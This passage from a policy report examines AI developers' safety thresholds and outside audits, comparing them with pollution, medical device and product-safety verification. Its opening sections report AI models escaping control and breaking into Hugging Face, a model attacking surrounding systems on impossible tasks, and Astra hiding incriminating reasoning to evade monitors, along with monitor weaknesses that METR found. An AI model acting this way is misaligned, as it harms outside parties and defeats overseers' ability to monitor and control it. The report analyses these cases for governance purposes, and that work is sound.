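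Outside experts soon asked whether the research model had reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the model had met the definition, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed (Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has blown past its own limits*). Johnston also thought this could be disputed, because one version of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind.

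OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In its first notice about the incident, updated on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) promised to review the matter under the Preparedness Framework and reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. In its longer account in August, OpenAI called the model "Internal Model 1" but did not give its rating. On 1 September, OpenAI described a different model as the first it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not given that rating to the model behind the break-in. It may have rated the research model High, or not rated it at all.

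The framework's scope could explain the missing rating. OpenAI never intended to release this model, and it could argue that a test is not among the other deployments the framework covers. If it reasoned this way, its decision resembles the coffee pot maker's mistake about scope.

A Critical rating after the incident would have changed little for the model, since OpenAI had already shut it down. But it would have shown whether the duty to halt development should have applied during training and testing.

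The incident also reopened the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that the research model had worked independently for days, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range autonomy. This does not prove the Midas Project right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different model. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. The incident shows that monitoring a model inside the company can matter as much as monitoring the company's customers.

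The break-in did not trigger a duty to report under SB 53. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily and then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models.

California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. It called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products are, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes at the company,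 the Associated Press reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, while the inquiry into the break-in continued, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

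| Event | What OpenAI then required | What it held up or cost |
|---|---|---|
| July: the break-in, with no rating announced | More isolated test environments; monitoring of all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools | A two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Its strictest security for work on Astra; monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including in everyday work | A pause in Astra projects that did not yet meet the new requirements |
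| 1 September: OpenAI declares Astra Critical | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Limited access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities; interruptions to some legitimate work |

The training pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, though the figure varied widely, and it did not estimate the cost of the delays.

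It is hard to tell how much of this burden came from the threshold. In September, OpenAI wrote that after the break-in it had paused training to make its systems more secure, which suggests it would have stopped some work even without a Critical level in its framework. But in August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The extra monitoring of Astra is better evidence of the threshold's influence, because OpenAI explicitly linked it to the finding of 7 August.

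In further tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of well-protected software and a goal, but no advice on how to reach it. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system and used them to take control of both, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours, and the attack on the browser took 41 hours, including the time Astra needed to adapt it from a less protected version of the browser to the official one.

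These results did not automatically give Astra a Critical rating, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company determined to avoid the Critical rating could have relied on that finding, but OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold.

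In the same announcement, it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale two days later as GPT-6 Astra, so the formal declaration did not start a new pause. Most of the slowdown had come in the preceding weeks.

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although the framework calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It paused projects that fell short of the stricter requirements, continued smaller experiments, and wrote some of the requirements while work continued. One could argue that the duty to halt did not apply until OpenAI confirmed the rating, and that by then the new standard was ready. The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision.

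Some of the safeguards were substantial. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work. It also monitored customers' sessions for signs that the model was acting without permission, and could automatically stop many of those sessions.

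OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in, with hacking tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible to complete honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did. A week after publishing the first results, OpenAI added that such a result does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings.

The system card also reports a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The monitoring also runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action may be complete before the system intervenes.

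### How much did the thresholds do?

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 is the clearest sign that a threshold can change a company's behaviour. Anthropic accepted extra costs even though the model had not caused a scandal and the company had not shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI also chose the higher rating when it was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex, and did so again with Astra in August. A self-interested bias towards judging their own models safe would have pushed both companies towards the lower level.

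The developers may have had other reasons to choose the higher rating. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, and The Next Web cites a journalist's complaint that OpenAI could boast about Astra's power and then take credit for slowing it down. After the break-in, OpenAI also needed to reassure customers and politicians. The fines under SB 53 probably mattered much less.

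Both companies also had considerable control over what the higher rating would require. A manufacturer that places a pacemaker in class III accepts duties already set by law. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, then interpreted its framework in a way that removed one of the duties that critics thought applied. It rated Astra Critical after spending several weeks writing and applying its own requirements for such a model. A high rating is less of a burden to a company that can also adjust the duties that follow.

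The ratings are better evidence of caution about capabilities than of adequate safeguards. OpenAI consulted outside testers and used their results in its decisions, but its own leaders decided when Astra was safe enough to release.

The public cases are also a biased sample. Companies usually announce safeguards when they activate them, but a company that wrongly concludes that a model is below a threshold, or that the framework does not cover it, may have nothing to announce. Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible.

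## Does third-party verification give more accurate results?

Third-party verification can be accurate, but hiring an outsider is not enough to ensure accuracy. In the best experiment on the question, auditors whom factories chose and paid reported about a third of the illegal pollution readings. When the factories no longer chose or paid the auditors, and other experts re-checked the auditors' work, the auditors reported about six in seven.

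### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could revoke an auditor's licence for inaccurate reports.

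But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. A lenient auditor could expect plants to hire it again.

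The researchers and the board tried a different system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. For the first group, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
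- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Plants | Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | Readings over the limit, according to the auditors |
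|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their auditor | 44% | 16% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 33% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from boilers, and most of the auditors' readings fell just below it. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the new incentives, not just from better auditors.

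About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the board saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

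Because the plants got all the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which is some evidence that the pay helped, but the study did not test it separately. The study also compares two kinds of outside audit. No group of plants declared its own emissions, so we can't tell whether the old audits were any better than self-declaration.

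Better auditors also had no effect on plants that stayed out of the scheme. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit. Some had closed or changed their products, but others claimed that the rules did not cover them. Whether a plant needed an audit depended on its products and how much wastewater it released. Auditors never visited plants that wrongly decided they were exempt.

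According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, Gujarat's pollution board approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks for the whole state in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software has chosen the auditors since March 2015, which J-PAL says leaves auditors and officials no discretion.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the approval of a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system. For years, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

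TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed how little medical gel the company was buying. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before visits. A court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

PIP classified its product correctly, and an outside body, TÜV Rheinland, carried out the review the law required. That review checked whether PIP had good procedures, but a company can document procedures well without following them. PIP could also prepare for the review because it was predictable, as Volkswagen could for tests of its diesel cars.

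TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. After several contradictory French judgments, the Paris appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

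The EU's 2017 medical device rules require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years to manufacturers whose quality systems they certify. The rules also set stricter requirements for notified bodies.

### Gas appliances that failed

Gas appliances provide a more recent test of outside assessment in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026), authorities in 13 countries bought 35 barbecues, 23 camping cookers and 16 gas stoves, which an independent laboratory tested. Of the 74 products, 54 (73%) failed: 23 (31%) because of missing documents or markings and 31 (42%) because of their performance. Camping cookers, for instance, often failed the high-temperature safety tests.

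Manufacturers of these products may not legally rely on self-assessment alone. Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/426 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a notified body must examine the technical design of a mass-produced gas appliance and attest that it meets the requirements. A notified body must also be involved in checking production, but the manufacturer can choose how, for example through product checks at random intervals or approval of its quality system.

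The campaign shows that faulty products can reach the market even when the law requires outside assessment, but it does not show that notified bodies approved them. Makers may have skipped the assessment, used a false certificate, or submitted a good sample and then built something worse. The Commission does not report how many of the failed appliances had valid certificates, a figure that would help distinguish these explanations.

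The 73% failure rate is higher than most of those given earlier for self-declared goods, but it also does not show that outside assessment works worse than self-declaration. The Commission does not say whether the authorities targeted suspicious appliances, and the tests covered different requirements. Many of the faults were minor. Authorities had rated 37 of the failures as low risk and ten as medium risk or worse, and were still assessing several others.

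### From declarations to outside checks

Energy Star switched to outside certification after investigators got its label for a petrol-powered alarm clock. The United States made a similar change for children's products in 2008, after repeated recalls of toys with lead paint. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act requires a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission to test products for children aged 12 or under against the applicable safety rules. The manufacturer or importer then signs a certificate based on the results. The manufacturer may own the laboratory if the commission is satisfied that the laboratory is protected from the company's influence.

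Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013. Excessive lead caused 19 of the recalls in 2008 and none in 2013. But recalls had already fallen to 50 in 2009, when outside testing was compulsory only for lead paint and a few other hazards. The commission did not enforce outside testing for most of the general toy standard until the end of 2011. The Act that required outside testing also lowered the limits for lead and raised the maximum fines. Outside testing may have contributed to the decline but cannot explain most of it.

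Testing costs were a heavy burden for small firms because a laboratory charges about the same to test a toy whether the maker sells 100 or 100,000. In 2011, Congress exempted registered small-batch makers from some outside tests, but not those for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint.

The Pentagon is now making a similar change for cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017, defence contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, and most have assessed themselves. Since 2020, many have also had to report their scores, which range from −203 to 110. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told the company that the true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million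 in 2025 to settle the case.

One case is weak evidence of how often contractors report false scores. But it shows that an outsider paid by the company can give an honest answer, and that the answer may not help the authorities if only the company receives it.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to make such scores more reliable. The Pentagon decides which level of assessment each contract needs, so a contractor cannot avoid outside assessment by rating its own work as low-risk. Self-assessment requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. Under the Pentagon's rule, contracts involving more sensitive information generally require certification by an outside assessor from the second phase, which starts on 10 November 2026, and the rule applies fully from November 2028. It is too early to know whether certified contractors suffer fewer break-ins.

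The Pentagon estimated that outside certification would cost a small company about 105,000 dollars over three years, compared with 37,000 dollars for self-assessment at the same level. It also expected more than 76,000 companies to need an outside certificate, which lasts three years. In November 2025, fewer than 100 organisations were authorised to carry out the assessments. If that number did not grow, each would eventually have to do more than 250 assessments a year, or about one every working day.

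### An agency that refused self-declaration

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an independent laboratory to approve most electrical equipment used at work. The European Commission asked it to accept suppliers' declarations for low-risk products instead, as the EU does. OSHA refused in December 2010 and gave its reasons in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (Federal Register, 2010).

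OSHA objected that self-declaration relies on checks after sale, when a dangerous product may already have hurt someone. It also worried that manufacturers had a financial interest in passing their own products, and that nobody would confirm they were competent to test them. Under the existing system, a laboratory tests a sample before sale and typically inspects each factory two to four times a year, while OSHA audits the laboratories annually.

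OSHA also lacked the power to order recalls. It estimated that running a system of self-declaration would cost it 360 million dollars a year, when its entire budget was 558 million. Overseeing the laboratories cost it about 1 million. These figures cover only the agency's costs, not the fees that manufacturers pay the laboratories.

OSHA's decision is weak evidence that laboratories are more accurate, because the law put the burden of proof on those who wanted change. OSHA could accept declarations only if substantial evidence showed that they would give workers a high degree of protection. People on both sides agreed that no data accurately compared the safety of equipment with and without third-party approval.

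Underwriters Laboratories, a large testing organisation, estimated that at least 20% of the products it received would have gone on sale with faults if it had not examined them. The European Commission replied that manufacturers often send in prototypes, and that under self-declaration they would find and fix many of the same faults themselves. Underwriters Laboratories earns money from certification and did not explain how it reached the estimate, and the Commission had no data to support its reply.

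Supporters of self-declaration pointed out that American carmakers certify their own cars. OSHA answered that a few large, well-known companies make most cars and that car recalls are very expensive, whereas many electrical products come from small, obscure firms. The earlier results for refrigerators and boilers suggest a similar pattern.

Under OSHA's system, a laboratory may also accept a manufacturer's own test results if it has found the manufacturer qualified. This saves time, but the laboratory remains responsible for the approval.

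### When assessors are scarce

Stricter rules can also reduce the number of assessors. After the PIP scandal, the EU made notified bodies for medical devices apply for designation again under tougher criteria. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted more than 8,000 applications for certificates under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, because hospitals might otherwise have run short of them.

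Many devices stayed on sale with certificates issued under the old rules. A shortage of assessors can therefore delay the stricter checks as well as new products.

### What makes an outside check reliable

The table compares how the schemes choose and control their assessors.

| Scheme | Who selects and pays the assessor | What the assessor examines | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Pollution, on scheduled visits | The board, in principle |
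| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers select at random; a central fund pays | Pollution, on scheduled visits | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | Procedures and documents, on announced visits | National authorities |
| US workplace equipment | The manufacturer | A sample product, then each factory | OSHA, every year |
| US children's products | The manufacturer or importer | Product samples | An accreditation body and the safety commission |
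| CMMC | The contractor | Security measures, documents and staff | An accreditation body and the Pentagon |

In most of these schemes, the company still selects and pays its assessor. The evidence from Gujarat is a good reason to change this, but adopting only one part of the Gujarat reform may not help, because Duflo and colleagues argue that its parts support each other. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, re-checks would give auditors only weak reasons to be honest, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

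Random assignment is easiest when many assessors can do the same job. In Gujarat, for example, dozens of firms could measure dust from a boiler. If only two laboratories can assess a product, the maker knows it will get one of them, and both may depend on the maker for other business.

Someone also has to repeat part of the assessor's work. The European Commission describes accreditation as an authoritative statement of a body's technical competence, but a competent auditor can still report readings it never took. The colleges in Gujarat could expose invented readings because they measured the same pollutants at the same places. Where an assessment relies on expert judgement, two honest assessors may disagree, so a difference between their results is weaker evidence of a bad audit.

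Penalties for dishonest assessors depend on these re-checks. Auditors could already lose their licences under Gujarat's old rules, but this had little effect while hardly anyone repeated their measurements. Liability to customers can also help, though establishing it in the PIP case took more than ten years of litigation.

The PIP case is the best evidence that assessors need access to the product and business records, and unannounced access to the factory. Gujarat's experiment succeeded even with scheduled visits, but it measured pollution that is hard to hide for long, while a company can much more easily swap the contents of a few barrels before a scheduled visit.

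Accurate reports also need a regulator that acts on them. Before the experiment, Gujarat's board distrusted the audits so much that it barely used them, and industry asked the High Court to abolish them because the board did not follow up. Plants had a reason to clean up only once they expected the board to receive accurate reports and punish the worst polluters.

India has since written several of these conditions into national rules. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require random assignment and bar auditors with financial or family ties to the project. Auditors who falsify data can lose their registration. But the rules also mention audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), which seems to conflict with random assignment. Auditors have the right to enter premises and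 take samples only when a government body assigns the audit. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The rules leave the fees, and how companies pay them, to later guidelines.

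## What outside checks on AI developers are required or proposed?

As of December 2026, no US or EU law requires an AI developer to have an outsider confirm its judgement that a model is below a capability threshold. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but these will mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by 31 December, and OpenAI has begun letting outside researchers assess its models from inside the company.

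Suppose a company tests a hacking model, rates it High but not Critical, and releases it with the safeguards a High rating requires. An outsider could check whether the rating is right, whether the safeguards work, or whether the company did the tests and reviews its framework requires. A company can follow its procedure exactly and still get the rating wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts that outsiders can help assess both capabilities and safeguards, but leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve them.

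| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Do outsiders check the capability rating? | Do they check the safeguards? | Do they check that the company followed its own procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Law; audits start in 2028 | Only indirectly | Mainly whether they match the framework | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | In use by companies that signed it | Yes, with exceptions | In part | No, the AI Office does |
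| White House commitment | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Depends on the auditors' contracts | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Voluntary; under way | No | Yes | In part |
| Federal licensing of auditors | Discussion draft | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect.

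The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's section on frameworks. This section also covers the reports companies publish with new models, the summaries they send the state about risks from models used in-house, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit can therefore cover a model the company never releases, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

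The developer of the earlier hacking model, which broke into four of 20 programs, might decide that four is not "many" and so not rate the model Critical. The auditor can check that the company ran the planned tests, that the right people made the decision and that the safeguards for a High rating were in place. If the company skipped an important test, the auditor must report it. But reading "many" as more than four does not clearly depart from the company's framework, so the auditor may have nothing to report. The ban on misleading statements is one way to question a published rating, but it has the same good-faith exemption as California's.

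The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, so the auditor may still have an incentive to report favourably in order to be hired again. The Act's audit provisions do not require anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

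The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The only materials the Act names are the unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes, so an auditor who wants to run new tests on a model may have to argue that the tests are necessary. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security,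 but where possible it must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

State officials may see no more than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, since the Act exempts any it holds from freedom of information requests.

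The attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow a framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit report that describes a failure would give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case. In the earlier model of incentives, the audit raises q much more for a company that breaks its own rules than for one that interprets them in its own favour.

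### External evaluators in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than Illinois on capabilities. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the serious risks the Code covers, as well as running their own tests. They must include any reports from these evaluators in the model safety report they send to the AI Office. An evaluator who gets better performance from the model than the company did can therefore show officials that the company underrated the model.

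The Code has two exceptions to its external evaluation requirement. A signatory does not need an external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable earlier model. It may also go ahead without one if it looked early enough for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

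The developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similarly safe, and that judgment helps determine whether anyone else tests the model. If the developer underestimates the model's risks, it may skip the outside test that would have exposed the mistake. The developer has to justify its judgment in the report, so the AI Office can question it.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. If the Commission decides to evaluate a model, it can appoint independent experts, who could check the developer's capability rating directly.

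### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published voluntary commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses Trump's title for the document, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

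The commitment's four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls include monitoring what models can do. An auditor of those controls could examine how a company reached a capability rating, if the contract allowed it.

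The White House says the companies will hire their auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. If each company writes its own standards, the auditors will measure the company against its own rules, much as they will in Illinois.

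A "morally binding" promise does not let any authority fine a company that breaks it. Public embarrassment may still have some effect, because all six companies have the same deadline and a missing auditor would be easy to notice, though a weak audit would be much harder to spot. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

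### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes from several of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presented them as a way of meeting its White House commitments.

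| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
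| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI |

These assessments examine how models behave and whether safeguards work. None of the four organisations has the job of deciding whether OpenAI was right to rate a model below High or Critical.

The assessors see much that earlier outside testers did not. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

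The agreement limits what the public will learn. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model was attacking other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July, it could tell the committee but could not publish the finding.

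Apollo Research has also accepted a limit on publishing what OpenAI staff tell it. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

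OpenAI also expects assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This was one of seven principles for outside assessment that it issued in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such delays are common in computer security because early publication could help attackers. They also let a company announce a problem and its fix at the same time.

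The four organisations differ in how independent they are. Transluce accepts computing power and desks from OpenAI but no money, although OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, though Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

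Critics say that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

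An assessor who could read OpenAI's internal messages before the Hugging Face break-in might have found the early warning that the company's managers missed. An assessor limited to test results and approved interviews would have had to know what to ask to find it.

Even limited access can be useful. In October 2026, METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several ways around it. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns the pace of AI research, so this assessment comes closer to checking a threshold finding than the assignments at OpenAI do.

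### Bills and licensed auditors

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. Legislators from both parties have released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organisations". According to DLA Piper, large frontier developers would have to hire one of these organisations to audit them.

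Licensing gives a government some control over auditors' competence and lets it remove those who approve everything. Illinois does not license AI auditors. But Gujarat's old system showed that the threat of losing a licence does little unless someone re-checks the auditors' work.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording on this was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

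The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a designated federal scheme instead, but only if the scheme's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. California and New York also let developers follow federal rules but do not insist on audits, Morrison Foerster notes. A federal law without comparable audit requirements would therefore not satisfy Illinois, but Congress could override the state's audit duty altogether.

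Some states are preparing for licensed auditors without yet requiring developers to use them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a Virginia measure, HB 797, that directs a state commission to recommend how to license verification organisations. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. In California, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for these organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits.

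A verification organisation's checks would depend on the standards it has to apply. If it certified only that a developer follows its own framework, its work would resemble an Illinois audit. If the standards defined a dangerous level of hacking ability, the organisation could test the model against that definition, and a developer could no longer avoid safeguards by writing a lenient definition of its own.

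### How sure can an auditor be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. In its definition, frontier AI auditing means that outsiders rigorously check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether the way it builds and runs its systems meets the relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". Under this definition, testing a public chatbot would not count as an audit, nor would checking only that the company has written a policy.

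The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
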